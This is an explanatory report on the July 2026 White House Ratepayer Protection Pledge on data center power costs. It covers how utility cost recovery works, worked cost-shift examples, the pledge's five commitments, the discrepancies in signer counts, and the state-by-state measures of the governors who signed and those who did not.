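# Governors and Data Center Operators in the White House Pledge on AI Power Costs, July 2026

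## How data center costs reach household bills, and what the White House asked for

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a set of five voluntary commitments about who pays for the electricity U.S. data centers use. Companies that sign promise to pay for the power plants and wires their data centers need, so that the cost does not end up on household bills. Seven technology companies signed on March 4, 2026. On July 23, President Donald Trump announced that 23 governors, all Republicans, had joined them, along with electric utilities, cooperatives and more than two dozen data center developers.

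A data center is a building full of computer servers. The largest ones, which companies now build for artificial intelligence, need hundreds of megawatts (MW) of power, and one megawatt is enough for several hundred homes. Hyperscalers are technology companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that run very large computing facilities. They own some of these buildings and lease others from data center operators, which build and run them. People usually call these operators developers when discussing construction. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility for electricity, though in this dispute the word mostly means households and small businesses.

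Whether the signers can keep data center costs off household bills depends on how the cost of a new substation reaches customers' bills.

### How a utility recovers its costs

An electric utility usually has no competitor for its wires, so a public body limits what it may charge. For investor-owned utilities, that body is the state utility commission. Setting rates takes three steps. The first is to decide how much revenue the utility should collect, as the City of Seattle, which runs its own utility, describes it.

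Data center costs reach household bills through the revenue requirement. E3 (2026), an energy consultancy, defines this as the yearly total that a utility must collect through rates to cover its expenses and earn a return on its investment. When a utility builds a $100 million substation, customers pay for it over decades, along with a profit to shareholders on the unpaid balance. A substation that a utility builds for one customer in 2026 can therefore still be in the revenue requirement in 2050, even if that customer has left.

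Next the commission uses a cost-of-service study to start dividing the total among rate classes, which are groups of customers who pay under the same prices, such as households or large industry. According to Synapse Energy, another consultancy, such a study mainly measures each class's number of customers, demand at the peak and energy use over the year. Metering and billing costs grow with the number of customers, and fuel costs grow with energy use. The cost of power plants and wires follows peak demand, because they have to be big enough for the hour of the year when demand is highest. A data center has very few meters, but because it runs day and night, it uses a great deal of energy and adds heavily to peak demand.

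*Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, from the national association of state regulators (NARUC), describes this second step as the fair division of "a set amount of costs." Because the amount is fixed before the division starts, the other customer classes pay whatever one class does not.

The last step is rate design, which turns each class's share of costs into a monthly charge, a charge per kilowatt-hour and, for big customers, a charge per kilowatt of peak demand. The utility writes these charges into a tariff, a document of rates, rules and terms that takes effect once the commission approves it. The commissioners can use judgment at every step. Synapse Energy calls the cost-of-service study a benchmark for rate design and says other factors also matter.

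Some costs bypass this division. Many utilities buy part of their power in regional markets, and when prices there rise, everyone's bill rises. Latitude Media, a trade publication, mainly blames data centers for the recent jump in one such charge, which the region's grid operator spreads across all customers.

### Who controls what

Data center costs reach household bills through many companies and public bodies, each of which controls a different part of the process.

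| Party | What it controls |
| --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers | How much computing capacity to buy or build, and where; contracts with utilities and power plants |
| Data center operators and developers | Sites, building schedules and the amount of power they request |
| Investor-owned utilities | Which plants and wires to propose, and which rates and contracts to put before the commission |
| Cooperatives and public power utilities | Their own rates, which their boards or city governments usually set |
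| State utility commissions | Approval of the rates and contracts of investor-owned utilities |
| Governors | Signatures and vetoes on state laws; in many states, the choice of commissioners |
| Regional grid operators, such as PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. | Wholesale markets and plans for the shared transmission grid |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Rules for wholesale power sales and interstate transmission |

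The White House has no row because the president does not approve retail rates. FERC, the federal body that comes closest to doing so, has also stayed out of retail rates. In June 2026, it ordered grid operators to revise how they connect data centers and other large customers. It left it to the states "to ensure that there is no cost shifting among retail customers," Latitude Media reported.

Governors have more influence, though less than their signatures might suggest. AARP's *What Gov. McMaster’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill*, a guide for older residents of South Carolina, describes how rates are set there. The Public Service Commission approves the rates of investor-owned utilities. The Office of Regulatory Staff reviews utilities' requests and represents the public interest, but does not make the final decision. State law generally directs regulators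 to keep what each class of customers pays as close as they can to what the utility spends on serving that class. The governor cannot change a rate or a utility contract by signing a pledge. AARP explains that, to have that effect, the protection generally has to appear in a law, a contract, an approved rate or a commission order.

### The cost shift, in numbers

A cost shift is the part of the cost of serving one customer or class of customers that other customers pay. Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and peak demand of 5,000 MW. For simplicity, assume every customer pays the same yearly price, $200,000 per megawatt of peak demand. A new data center then adds 500 MW to that peak.

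The effect on other customers depends on how much the utility has to spend to serve the new data center, which can't be determined from the 500 MW figure alone.

| Added yearly cost | New total cost | Price per MW | Data center operator pays | Other customers pay | Change for the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $1,050 million | $190,909 | $95 million | $955 million | $45 million less (−4.5%) |
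| $100 million | $1,100 million | $200,000 | $100 million | $1,000 million | none |
| $200 million | $1,200 million | $218,182 | $109 million | $1,091 million | $91 million more (+9%) |

In the bottom row, the operator pays $109 million for service that costs $200 million, and the other customers pay the remaining $91 million, which is the cost shift. In the top row, the operator instead pays $95 million for service that costs $50 million, and the extra $45 million goes toward plants and wires that the other customers were already paying for.

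If serving the data center adds $100 million a year, which is its 500 MW times the old average price, the other customers' bills don't change. If it adds X million dollars a year, their total changes by (X − 100) × 10/11 million dollars, because they account for 5,000 of the 5,500 MW. Their bills go up when a new megawatt costs more than the old average and down when it costs less.

Pierce, in a Kansas newspaper, gives an estimate of $1,642 for the average yearly residential bill in 2023. The increase in the bottom row, 9.09% before rounding, would add about $149 to that bill, and the saving in the top row would reduce it by about $75.

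Real utilities fall throughout this table. One with idle plants and room on its lines is near the top, and one that has to build a gas plant and a long transmission line for the new customer is nearer the bottom. CloudHQ, a data center company with an obvious interest in the answer, argues in a memo that large new customers lower rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs. It cites an estimate by PG&E, a California utility, that each additional 1,000 MW of data centers may save PG&E's customers roughly 1 to 2% on monthly bills in the long term. But CloudHQ concedes that this logic can fail when the new customer requires spending that is large relative to the system's current average cost, which is the same break-even condition.

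So an executive who promises lower bills and a candidate who warns of higher ones can both be right, about different utilities or different years. Research has not settled which outcome is more common. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that quantitative studies so far have found no evidence of systematic cost shifting, but warns that there are only a few such studies, most of which use historical data and many of which rely on correlation. Results from years when utilities had spare capacity are a weak guide to how costs will shift when utilities have to build more.

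Someone also has to decide which costs a data center has added. A new power plant serves the data center and the neighboring town through the same wires, and a utility that was already going to replace an old line may build a bigger one. Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that it is hard to separate the cost of serving data centers from the cost of serving everyone else. Much of the fighting before commissions is about how to make that separation.

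### From the State of the Union to July 23

Residential electricity prices rose 27% from 2021 to 2025, according to *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis of federal data and a March 2026 survey. Three-quarters of adults surveyed said their home energy costs had gone up in the last few years. Of those, 43% called data centers a major reason, while 64% blamed utilities that want to make more money. Republicans and Democrats blamed data centers at similar rates.

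In his State of the Union address on February 24, Trump said many Americans worried that demand from data centers could "unfairly drive up their electric utility bills," as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He said technology companies would have to supply their own power. In January, the administration had already reached an agreement with governors in the PJM region about new power plants there.

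On March 4 the heads of the companies came to the White House, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge. The same day Trump issued a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which declares that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States." The next day NARUC (2026) published a response from its president, Ann Rendahl of the Washington state commission, who appreciated the effort to keep data center costs from being passed on to other customers.

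The White House then sought more signatories. *Gov. Gianforte Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge to Protect Montana Consumers* (Montana Governor's Office, 2026), dated July 8, announced that Governor Greg Gianforte had "recently" signed, as one of several governors. On July 13, *White House to rally utilities, data centers for AI power cost pledge* (Reuters, 2026) cited three people familiar with the plans, who described an event in the coming weeks for utilities, companies that build and run data centers for the big technology firms, and governors of states leading the power build-out. The event was held on July 23 at the headquarters of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in Washington. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) noted that day that Politico had reported several Republican signatures earlier in the month. At least one of the signatures Trump announced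 was therefore more than two weeks old.

Political concerns help explain the event's timing. The Reuters story said the administration hoped to avoid a political backlash over rising bills. *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the event in the context of the November midterm elections and judged that the March pledge had done little to reassure voters. A survey that ended four days before the event supports that judgment. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Majorities of both Democrats (69%) and Republicans (54%) were opposed.

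That rise came in the months right after seven of the largest companies in the field had promised to cover their own power costs. It doesn't by itself show that the pledge failed, since people object to data centers over water, noise and land as well as bills. But the same respondents' views of AI in general had barely changed, so whatever changed their minds had to do with the data centers themselves.

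### The five commitments

The March version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* opens by calling on hyperscalers and AI companies to pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, "no matter what." The companies then agree to protect consumers from price hikes due to data centers and to lower their electricity costs in the long term, and the pledge lists five commitments.

1. **New power supply.** Companies will build, bring or buy the generation they need for their new demand and pay its full cost. The power has to come from plants that are new or "otherwise additive," which presumably means supply that the grid would not have had without them. Where possible, companies will also add capacity that serves the broader public.
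2. **Delivery.** Companies will pay for all new power delivery upgrades that their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs." A network upgrade is work on shared parts of the grid, as opposed to the line and substation that serve one customer.
3. **Payment with or without use.** Wherever they build, companies will negotiate separate rate structures with utilities and state governments. They will pay those rates for the power and infrastructure that utilities bring online for them, whether they use the electricity or not.
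4. **Local jobs.** Companies will hire from the communities where they build and set up training programs.
5. **Resilience.** Companies will coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available when power is scarce.

Only the first three bear on household bills. For the invented utility, the first two would have the operator in the bottom row pay the whole $200 million in costs it causes instead of $109 million, and the other customers would still pay $1,000 million. The third covers a case that the table leaves out, in which the utility spends the money but the data center never opens. Without a contract that obliges the operator to pay anyway, the other customers owe the full $200 million, and their bills go up by 20%.

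The first three commitments do not obviously deliver the other promise, lower bills. If an operator pays exactly what it costs to serve, other customers' bills stay the same. For those bills to fall, the operator has to pay more than that and contribute to the cost of existing plants and wires. In the top row of the table, a literal reading of "full cost" would have the operator pay $50 million, and other customers would lose the $45 million saving that ordinary average pricing gave them. Presumably nobody at the White House intended that reading, but the phrase sets only a minimum for what operators pay.

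The pledge is vague in other places too. It does not define which plants count as additive or what makes a contribution to network upgrades adequate. The rate structures that companies "voluntarily negotiate" require a utility's agreement and, if the utility is investor-owned, a commission's approval. Trump's proclamation uses firmer language than the pledge. It says the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. The pledge does not use that word and says the companies "agree to protect" consumers.

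### What the governors signed, and what the companies signed

The July copy of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* repeats the five commitments almost word for word and adds a paragraph headed "Addendum." In it, the 23 governors listed below the text pledge to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." The purpose is still to protect consumers from price hikes and to lower their costs in the long term.

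The addendum is a different kind of promise from the one the companies made in March. Governors have no data centers to power or utility bills to settle, so they cannot carry out the companies' five commitments. The addendum instead asks for "principles" and lets each governor judge what the office allows. It is non-binding, which nobody disputes, and it sets no deadline and names no law, tariff or commission case.

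The pledge may still matter. Jeff Dennis, who runs the Electricity Customer Alliance, told the news outlet NOTUS that the new signers make "a meaningful difference" because they help advance the pledge at the institutions with the authority to make it enforceable (*Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*).

The public documents do not establish whether the utilities and developers also signed the addendum. The copy with the addendum carries only governors' names. A later White House web page, *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*, lists utilities, cooperatives and developers as "backing the pledge" and summarizes the five commitments that companies make when they sign, but does not mention an addendum. EPA (2026), in its release on the event, described the expansion as extending "those obligations" to utilities, developers and states, which implies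 that they all took on the same five commitments.

That reading works well enough for a developer, which can buy power, pay for a substation and sign a contract with a minimum payment. But a utility cannot negotiate a separate rate structure with itself, and utilities recover the cost of upgrades from customers rather than absorbing it. The addendum's wording would suit a utility much better.

The utilities' own statements do not resolve the question. The White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) collects reactions from the day of the event, including American Electric Power's statement that its operating companies "have signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge" and a similar one from the Tennessee Valley Authority. Neither statement mentions an addendum or separate terms. Pierce reports a fuller account from a spokesperson for Tri-County Electric Cooperative in Oklahoma, who said participants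 pledge "to support policies and practices that protect ratepayers." That phrase is in neither the five commitments nor the addendum, and it is weaker than both. It could be a press officer's paraphrase or come from a third text.

Several utilities did not think signing required anything new of them. Indiana Michigan Power said it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking." The chief executive of PPL, which owns utilities in Pennsylvania and elsewhere, pointed out that PPL had been early to set up separate rate classes and enforceable tariffs for large customers.

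### Why the counts differ

Every July 23 report lists 23 governors, but the company counts differ slightly. NOTUS counted 55 utilities, 106 cooperatives and 28 data center developers. Boak and Daly, using White House figures, reported at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 developers. MeriTalk reported 29 developers and more than 150 "electricity sellers," a category that combines utilities and cooperatives. Tri-County's statement said the cooperative was among the first 188 "utilities" to sign. That number fits only if developers count as utilities, since 55 utilities, 106 cooperatives and 27 developers add up to 188.

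Reported counts range from 27 to 29, most likely because signatures were still coming in while reporters wrote. NOTUS's figures add up to 189 companies, or 212 signers including the governors. Those totals fit the "nearly 200" in States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026) and the "more than 200 additional" signers in the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026).

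The later White House page lists more than 300 organizations, and late signatures on one afternoon could not explain a difference that large. Part of the difference is real growth, as the page lists about 200 cooperatives, nearly double the July figure, and 41 data center companies besides the seven that signed in March. Part also comes from how the White House counts organizations. The total includes the governors and the original seven companies. American Electric Power is listed separately from companies it owns, including AEP Ohio, AEP Texas, Appalachian Power and Kentucky Power. Southern Company has one entry, and its three electric utilities share another.

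Trade associations also signed. The American Public Power Association did so "on behalf of public power," though each city or district utility sets its own rates. The association published a list of 17 public power signers. One of them, ElectriCities of North Carolina, is missing from the White House page, so the count of 300 may be slightly low.

The White House page says *The Wall Street Journal* and other skeptics have questioned how anyone can enforce the pledge when state regulators and the buyers and sellers of electricity set power prices. It answers that the pledge now has commitments from "every one of them," but no state utility commission is on the list. The governors appear to stand in for the regulators, though in South Carolina, the case AARP describes, the governor does not approve rates.

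The White House also claims that the pledge now covers 80% of all power delivered to American homes and businesses, and protects 263 million people when someone builds a data center near them. It does not explain how it calculated these figures. The 23 states hold well under half of the country's population, so the figures must rest mainly on the utilities. A household in Long Beach or San Francisco may well count, even though California's governor did not sign, because Southern California Edison and PG&E are on the list. "Covers" here can only mean that a household's utility or governor has signed the pledge. The figures don't measure how many households a commission-approved rate or contract protects from the cost of the next data center. The White House gave the share as 80% on July 23 and as "roughly 80%" on the later page, after the list had grown by about a hundred names, most of them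 cooperatives.

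## Which governors signed, which did not, and what they pointed to

The White House's July copy of the pledge lists 23 governors: Kay Ivey of Alabama, Mike Dunleavy of Alaska, Sarah Sanders of Arkansas, Brian Kemp of Georgia, Brad Little of Idaho, Mike Braun of Indiana, Kim Reynolds of Iowa, Jeff Landry of Louisiana, Tate Reeves of Mississippi, Mike Kehoe of Missouri, Greg Gianforte of Montana, Jim Pillen of Nebraska, Joe Lombardo of Nevada, Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota, Mike DeWine of Ohio, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, Henry McMaster of South Carolina, Larry Rhoden of South Dakota, Bill Lee of Tennessee, Greg Abbott of Texas, Spencer Cox of Utah, Patrick Morrisey of West Virginia and Mark Gordon of Wyoming.

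Almost every Republican governor had signed the pledge. Straight Arrow News, in *Trump expanding pledge to keep AI data centers from costing Americans more*, counted 26 Republican governors in all. The three who had not signed were Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont.

### Where the signers govern

Reuters had reported that the White House wanted governors of the states leading the power build-out, and several of them signed, including those of Texas and Georgia. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Kemp joins Trump effort to shield consumers from data center power costs* (2026) calls Georgia one of the hottest markets for data centers. Ohio has about 200 data centers, the sixth-most of any state, according to *DeWine Takes Action on Data Centers* (Downs, 2026).

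The most notable governor who did not sign is Abigail Spanberger of Virginia, a Democrat whose state has the largest data center market in the world, in the suburbs of Washington. Dominion Energy, the state's main utility, did sign. Virginia households already had a binding rule by then. In November 2025, well before the companies or governors signed, the State Corporation Commission, which approves Dominion's rates, created a separate rate class for very large customers, according to *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Klaus and MacCarthy (2026).

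In the PJM region, where data centers have done the most to raise a charge that everyone pays, only four of the 13 states' governors signed: those of Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia. The other nine are all Democrats. A governor's party predicts whether they signed much better than the amount of construction in their state does.

### What the signers pointed to

In the addendum, the governors promised to act as far as their positions allow, so a fair way to judge a signature is by what the governor has already done in office and whether it bears on electric bills. The table covers the 11 governors whose statements or state measures drew the most attention, plus Stitt, whose state passed a law that its legislators tied to the pledge.

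| State (governor) | Measure | Kind | In place before July 2026? | Who linked it to the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia (Kemp) | Georgia Power's rate freeze | Utility rate agreement | Yes | Trump |
| Georgia (Kemp) | Rule on billing very large customers | Commission order | Yes, January 2025 | — |
| Idaho (Little) | None named | Statement | — | — |
| Indiana (Braun) | Meta's agreement for its Lebanon data center | Deal with one company | Yes, by March 2026 | WFYI, a public broadcaster |
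| Indiana (Braun) | House Bill 1007 | Law | Yes, May 2025 | — |
| Louisiana (Landry) | Meta's agreements for its Richland Parish data center | Deals with one company | Yes | Landry and the White House |
| Louisiana (Landry) | Conditions on a data center tax exemption | Executive order | Yes, June 2026 | — |
| Missouri (Kehoe) | None identified | Signature | — | — |
| Montana (Gianforte) | None named | Statement | — | — |
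| Nebraska (Pillen) | LB 1261 and LB 1010 | Laws | Yes, 2026 session | Pillen |
| Nebraska (Pillen) | Data center task force and end of tax incentives | Executive order | No, July 2026 | Pillen (the task force) |
| Ohio (DeWine) | Pause on new tax exemptions | Governor's decision | Yes, May 2026 | — |
| Ohio (DeWine) | Payment rules for very large customers | Commission order | Yes | — |
| Oklahoma (Stitt) | Data Center Consumer Ratepayer Protection Act | Law | Yes, signed in May 2026 | State legislators |
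| Texas (Abbott) | Senate Bill 6 | Law | Yes, 2025 | — |
| Texas (Abbott) | Orders to the state's electricity regulators | Governor's directive | Yes, June 2026 | — |
| Utah (Cox) | None named | Statement | — | — |
| Wyoming (Gordon) | "Data Centers the Wyoming Way" | Executive order | Yes, June 2026 | — |

Almost all the measures in the table were in place before July, so the governors' signatures did not cause them, though the March pledge could have influenced some of the later ones. By February 20, state legislators had already filed more than 300 data center bills in 30 states, according to Klaus and MacCarthy, and 18 of those bills would have required a separate rate class for large customers.

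#### Laws in Nebraska, Oklahoma and Indiana

Nebraska Governor Pillen made the clearest connection between the pledge and state law. His office's *Gov. Pillen Joins White House Roundtable to Highlight Ratepayer Protections* presents the pledge as reinforcing "policies that are already in place" and names two laws from the 2026 session. LB 1261 lets a private company build a power plant for a single very large customer, at that customer's expense. LB 1010 lets the state's public utilities set separate rates for large customers. Nebraska's utilities are publicly owned, so the legislature and the utilities' boards handle much of what a utility commission handles in other states.

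LB 1261 is narrower than Pillen's release suggests. The release describes a law that moved all of the cost of new generation onto "the large corporation," but the private-plant provision applies only to the very largest sites, according to his office's account at a ceremonial signing in June, *Gov. Pillen, Senators, Public Power Representatives Celebrate New Energy Opportunities*. A large data center below that size would depend on LB 1010 and the rates its local utility set.

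Oklahoma has the most direct link to Washington. Stitt signed the Data Center Consumer Ratepayer Protection Act in May, and it took effect on July 1. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Boles, Green Applaud Governor for Signing Bill Protecting Consumers* (2026), the law had 36 co-authors from both parties and "aligns with" Trump's March proclamation. That wording doesn't establish that the pledge led to the law, but it shows legislators using the pledge to argue for it.

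Braun promised more than Indiana's law appears to require. WFYI (2026) reported on March 9 that the governor said any data center moving to the state would have to provide 100% of its own energy, as in the deal for Meta's data center in Lebanon, Indiana. The State of Indiana's *Nuclear signings*, a release about several energy bills, describes the state's 2025 law, House Bill 1007, as making large new customers pay 80% of the cost of the infrastructure built for them. If the law did no more than that, it would not settle who pays the other 20%, which the company should cover under the pledge. Braun could get companies to pay it through deals like Meta's, but each deal would bind only the company that signed it.

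#### Tax breaks in Louisiana, Ohio and Nebraska

Governors usually have more control over tax incentives than over electric rates, and several used them. In his June 25 executive order, *Louisiana Ratepayer and Community Protection Initiative*, Louisiana Governor Landry told the state's economic development agency to write conditions for companies that want the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. One condition is that companies pay for the power plants and lines their projects need. The agency had 90 days to propose the conditions, so Landry signed the White House pledge about two months before they were due.

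This gives the state leverage, because the exemption is worth a lot of money to a company filling a building with servers. But a company can escape the conditions by giving up the exemption, and Landry's order expressly leaves the powers of the Louisiana Public Service Commission unchanged. That commission, not the governor, decides what Entergy, the state's largest utility, may charge.

Louisiana Radio Network reported that Landry signed the order a week after *The Advocate*, a Louisiana newspaper, wrote about Entergy's plan to buy a power plant in Texas, partly to supply Meta's data center in Richland Parish. The purchase would cost the average Entergy household $8 a month. In its July 23 announcement, the White House listed the same data center as a success because Meta pays 100% of the costs to connect it. Both accounts can be true, because connection costs do not include the cost of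 a power plant bought to run the data center. States Newsroom reported that Landry told the July 23 roundtable the state's deal with Meta would save Louisiana $2.6 billion, and that he credited Meta with the revenue behind five-figure bonuses for teachers in the parish. Those bonuses come from local revenue and do not affect the price of power.

DeWine and Pillen went further and restricted tax breaks. DeWine paused consideration of new exemptions in late May. Pillen ended data centers' access to Nebraska's main incentive program, as the governor's office announced in *Gov. Pillen Signs Executive Order on Data Centers*. Pillen recalled having called for a pause in data center construction early in the administration, but at the June signing of LB 1261 had described Nebraska as "incredibly open for business."

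Ending a tax break saves taxpayers money but doesn't change who pays for a substation. Landry's approach has a better chance of affecting electric bills because it makes the tax break depend on paying for the grid. In Ohio, the protection for ratepayers comes instead from a commission order that requires very large customers to pay for what utilities build for them. When he signed the pledge, DeWine made a general statement, quoted by Downs, about protecting consumers and growing "without shifting costs onto the people we serve."

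Gordon's order in Wyoming is the loosest of the group because agencies can follow it without any rate changing. WyoFile, in *Gov. Gordon demands data center developers do it the Wyoming way*, described it as five pages of principles with an instruction to state agencies to coordinate, so that data centers do not raise existing customers' rates, harm communities or threaten water supplies.

#### Regulators in Texas and Georgia

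On June 10 Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission of Texas, whose members the governor appoints, to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need. According to the governor's office's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, the commission and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, had to deliver a memo on further steps by July 17, and work on cutting households' transmission costs had to start by July 31. The directive built on Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law about connecting large customers to the grid. The law already gave the commission until December 31 to study and change how Texas divides the cost of the grid, E&E News reported in *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown*.

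On July 24, the day after the event in Washington, Abbott published the regulators' answer to his request that data centers lower household bills. The release, the Texas Governor's Office's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026), does not mention the pledge. Under the first item on its list, data centers would pay for their own transmission lines and then contribute toward "meaningfully reducing residential electric bills." Most of the other governors' measures lack such a contribution. Abbott's request requires data centers to pay more than it costs to serve them, because other customers' bills would not fall otherwise. The list combines "actions taken and underway," however, so a reader can't tell from it how much is already in effect.

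Kemp has less power over rates because Georgia's Public Service Commission, whose five members are elected by voters, regulates Georgia Power. In January 2025, the commission unanimously approved a rule for customers above 100 MW (Georgia Public Service Commission, *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers*, 2025). In 2026, state legislators considered but did not pass a bill that would have barred utilities from charging regular customers for data centers' electricity costs.

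Georgia Governor Brian Kemp said of protecting people's wallets, "We're proving that in Georgia," in a statement the White House included in *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers*. Trump gave the example, congratulating Kemp and Georgia Power on a freeze of base rates, the part of the bill that mostly covers plants, wires and running costs rather than fuel. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the freeze lasts through the end of 2028, and that Georgia Power has agreed to make rates in its next agreement $8.50 a month lower than they would otherwise have been. The White House announcement wrongly says the freeze lasts "through 2029." Kemp expects further cuts as more data centers and factories arrive. The freeze keeps base rates at a high level, because it followed six increases in three years. Those increases added about $43 to a typical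 monthly bill, roughly five times the promised $8.50 reduction.

#### Statements in Idaho, Montana, Utah and Missouri

The remaining governors in the table stated principles. Little said the rule must be that "existing customers are not left paying the bill for new development" and that communities should have a voice when companies propose large data centers (Idaho Governor's Office, *Gov. Little joins President Trump at White House*, 2026). He cited Idaho's work on nuclear energy, but no law or tariff that makes a data center pay. Gianforte's July 8 release mainly restates the five commitments and adds that Montana is "proud to join" them. Cox thanked Trump for holding data centers accountable. Missouri officials confirmed Kehoe's signature by July 15, according to *GOP governors, utilities join Trump data center pledge* (Plautz, Colman and colleagues, 2026).

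A state whose governor gave only a bare statement may still have protections, since its commission may have approved a tariff the governor didn't mention. But for these states, the signature is not evidence of protection. A Boise resident can learn from the pledge what Little thinks should happen, but not whether a new data center will raise the household's bill.

### Why the others are missing

The White House does not seem to have asked Democratic governors to sign. Spokespeople for Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland told NOTUS that neither governor had been invited, and Guillén reported that Democratic governors had heard nothing from the White House.

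Shapiro and Moore would have been obvious governors to approach about the pledge. Both took part in the January agreement on new power plants in the PJM region, which EPA put at more than $15 billion of new generation. That agreement said data centers should pay for plants built on their behalf whether or not they use the power, which is also the pledge's third commitment. On July 23, White House spokeswoman Taylor Rogers complained that PJM had failed to carry out the "bipartisan" statement of principles, as Boak (2026) reported in *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*. She said all 13 governors in the region had signed it. Six months after the agreement, four governors from those 13 states had signed the pledge, and no policy disagreement explains why the other nine had not.

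States Newsroom reported that the three remaining Republicans, DeSantis, Ayotte and Scott, "declined to sign," but it gave no reasons from any of them. New Hampshire and Vermont are not major data center markets, so Ayotte and Scott may have had little to gain. DeSantis is unlikely to have objected to the pledge's aim, since he signed a state law with the same purpose in May.

### What the non-signers did instead

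DeSantis said Florida's law would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses. If the law works that way, it does what the pledge promises, and a customer or consumer advocate can hold a utility to it.

In June, Shapiro announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards, which would require developers to pay the full cost of new power plants built to serve them and to meet environmental and other conditions. His administration has asked the legislature to write the standards into law and to make the state's sales tax exemption for data centers depend on meeting them. Klaus and MacCarthy give a projected cost for that exemption of more than $517 million a year by fiscal year 2030–31, which suggests how much pressure a state can apply by attaching conditions to it. Shapiro's plan is close to what Landry, a Republican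 who signed the pledge, ordered in Louisiana.

The week before Trump's event, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order banning the construction of large data centers for a year, the first such ban by a state. Maine had come close, but Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed a moratorium bill. New Jersey's legislators chose to regulate rates instead, and by July 1 they had sent their governor a bill on data center tariffs. According to *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor* (Lutz, 2026), the bill covers both existing and new data centers that use at least 50 MW, whereas the pledge deals only with companies' new demand. Delaware followed in August with its own laws.

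We can compare these choices using the invented utility from the previous section. Its customers pay $1 billion a year before the data center arrives. The data center adds either $200 million or $50 million to the utility's yearly costs.

| What the state does | Others pay if the data center adds $200 million | Others pay if it adds $50 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The governor signs the pledge and nothing else changes | $1,091 million | $955 million |
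| A law bars the utility from shifting costs to other customers | $1,000 million | $955 million |
| The state halts construction | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

If a governor only signs the pledge, existing rates determine the outcome. A law like the one DeSantis described would remove the $91 million increase in the expensive case. In the cheap case, it need not cost households anything, because a ban on passing costs along doesn't stop a data center from paying more than the costs it adds. This assumes that the commission can work out what the data center added, which is the main difficulty.

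New York's halt is the surest protection in the expensive case, because a data center that isn't built creates no costs to shift. It also gives up the $45 million saving in the cheap case, along with the construction jobs and local taxes. The halt lasts only a year, and the state will then face the question of who pays again unless it has written new rates.

Until the legislature acts, Shapiro's standards carry more weight than a signature on the pledge but less than a law. No governor in the region can solve the problem of shared wholesale prices alone. Pennsylvania is in PJM's markets with Virginia and Ohio, so its households help pay when data centers in those states push up wholesale prices, however strict Pennsylvania is with its own developers.

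### Why the White House wanted governors

The official argument for adding governors is that tech companies alone do not decide what a household pays. EPA described the aim as reaching "the full chain of parties" behind a family's bill. Rogers said the purpose was to ensure that everyone who builds and powers data centers "covers their own costs," as quoted in *Indiana governor signs Trump data center ratepayer protection pledge* (Indiana Capital Chronicle, 2026).

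There is something to this, since a company cannot settle its rates without a utility and often a commission. A governor who has publicly promised to help will find it awkward to veto a ratepayer bill or to appoint a commissioner who is indifferent to the subject. Klaus and MacCarthy see a political use as well. They argue that the companies hoped to make it safe for politicians to support ratepayer protection and the growth of AI at the same time. (The Brookings Institution, which published their commentary, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.)

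The White House's examples are weak evidence that governors' signatures matter. In its July 23 announcement, it credits the pledge with "already delivering real relief" and lists deals in seven states, including Michigan and Wisconsin, whose Democratic governors did not sign. The deals are mostly agreements between utilities and the companies they serve, and they were in place before the governors' part of the pledge was announced.

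Critics think the event was about the election. Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, accused Trump of staging "PR stunts" while electricity prices rose, by an average of 18% since he took office, according to the group. That figure includes every cause of higher prices, so it is weak evidence of the effect of data centers. Environmentalists and others told Politico that the voluntary pledge was more of a photo-op, meant to distract from fuel prices that had soared because of the Iran war.

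The guest list is better evidence for the critics than the price figures. The administration left out Democrats who had already agreed to similar terms in January. It then included, among the published reactions to an official event, a statement from the Republican Governors Association, which works to elect Republican governors, that the AI boom "should cut your power bill, not spike it." That looks a lot like a campaign message. But politicians who want publicity can also have a policy. Abbott, Pillen and Stitt had ordered or signed measures with some force before July 23, and the partisan event doesn't weaken those measures.

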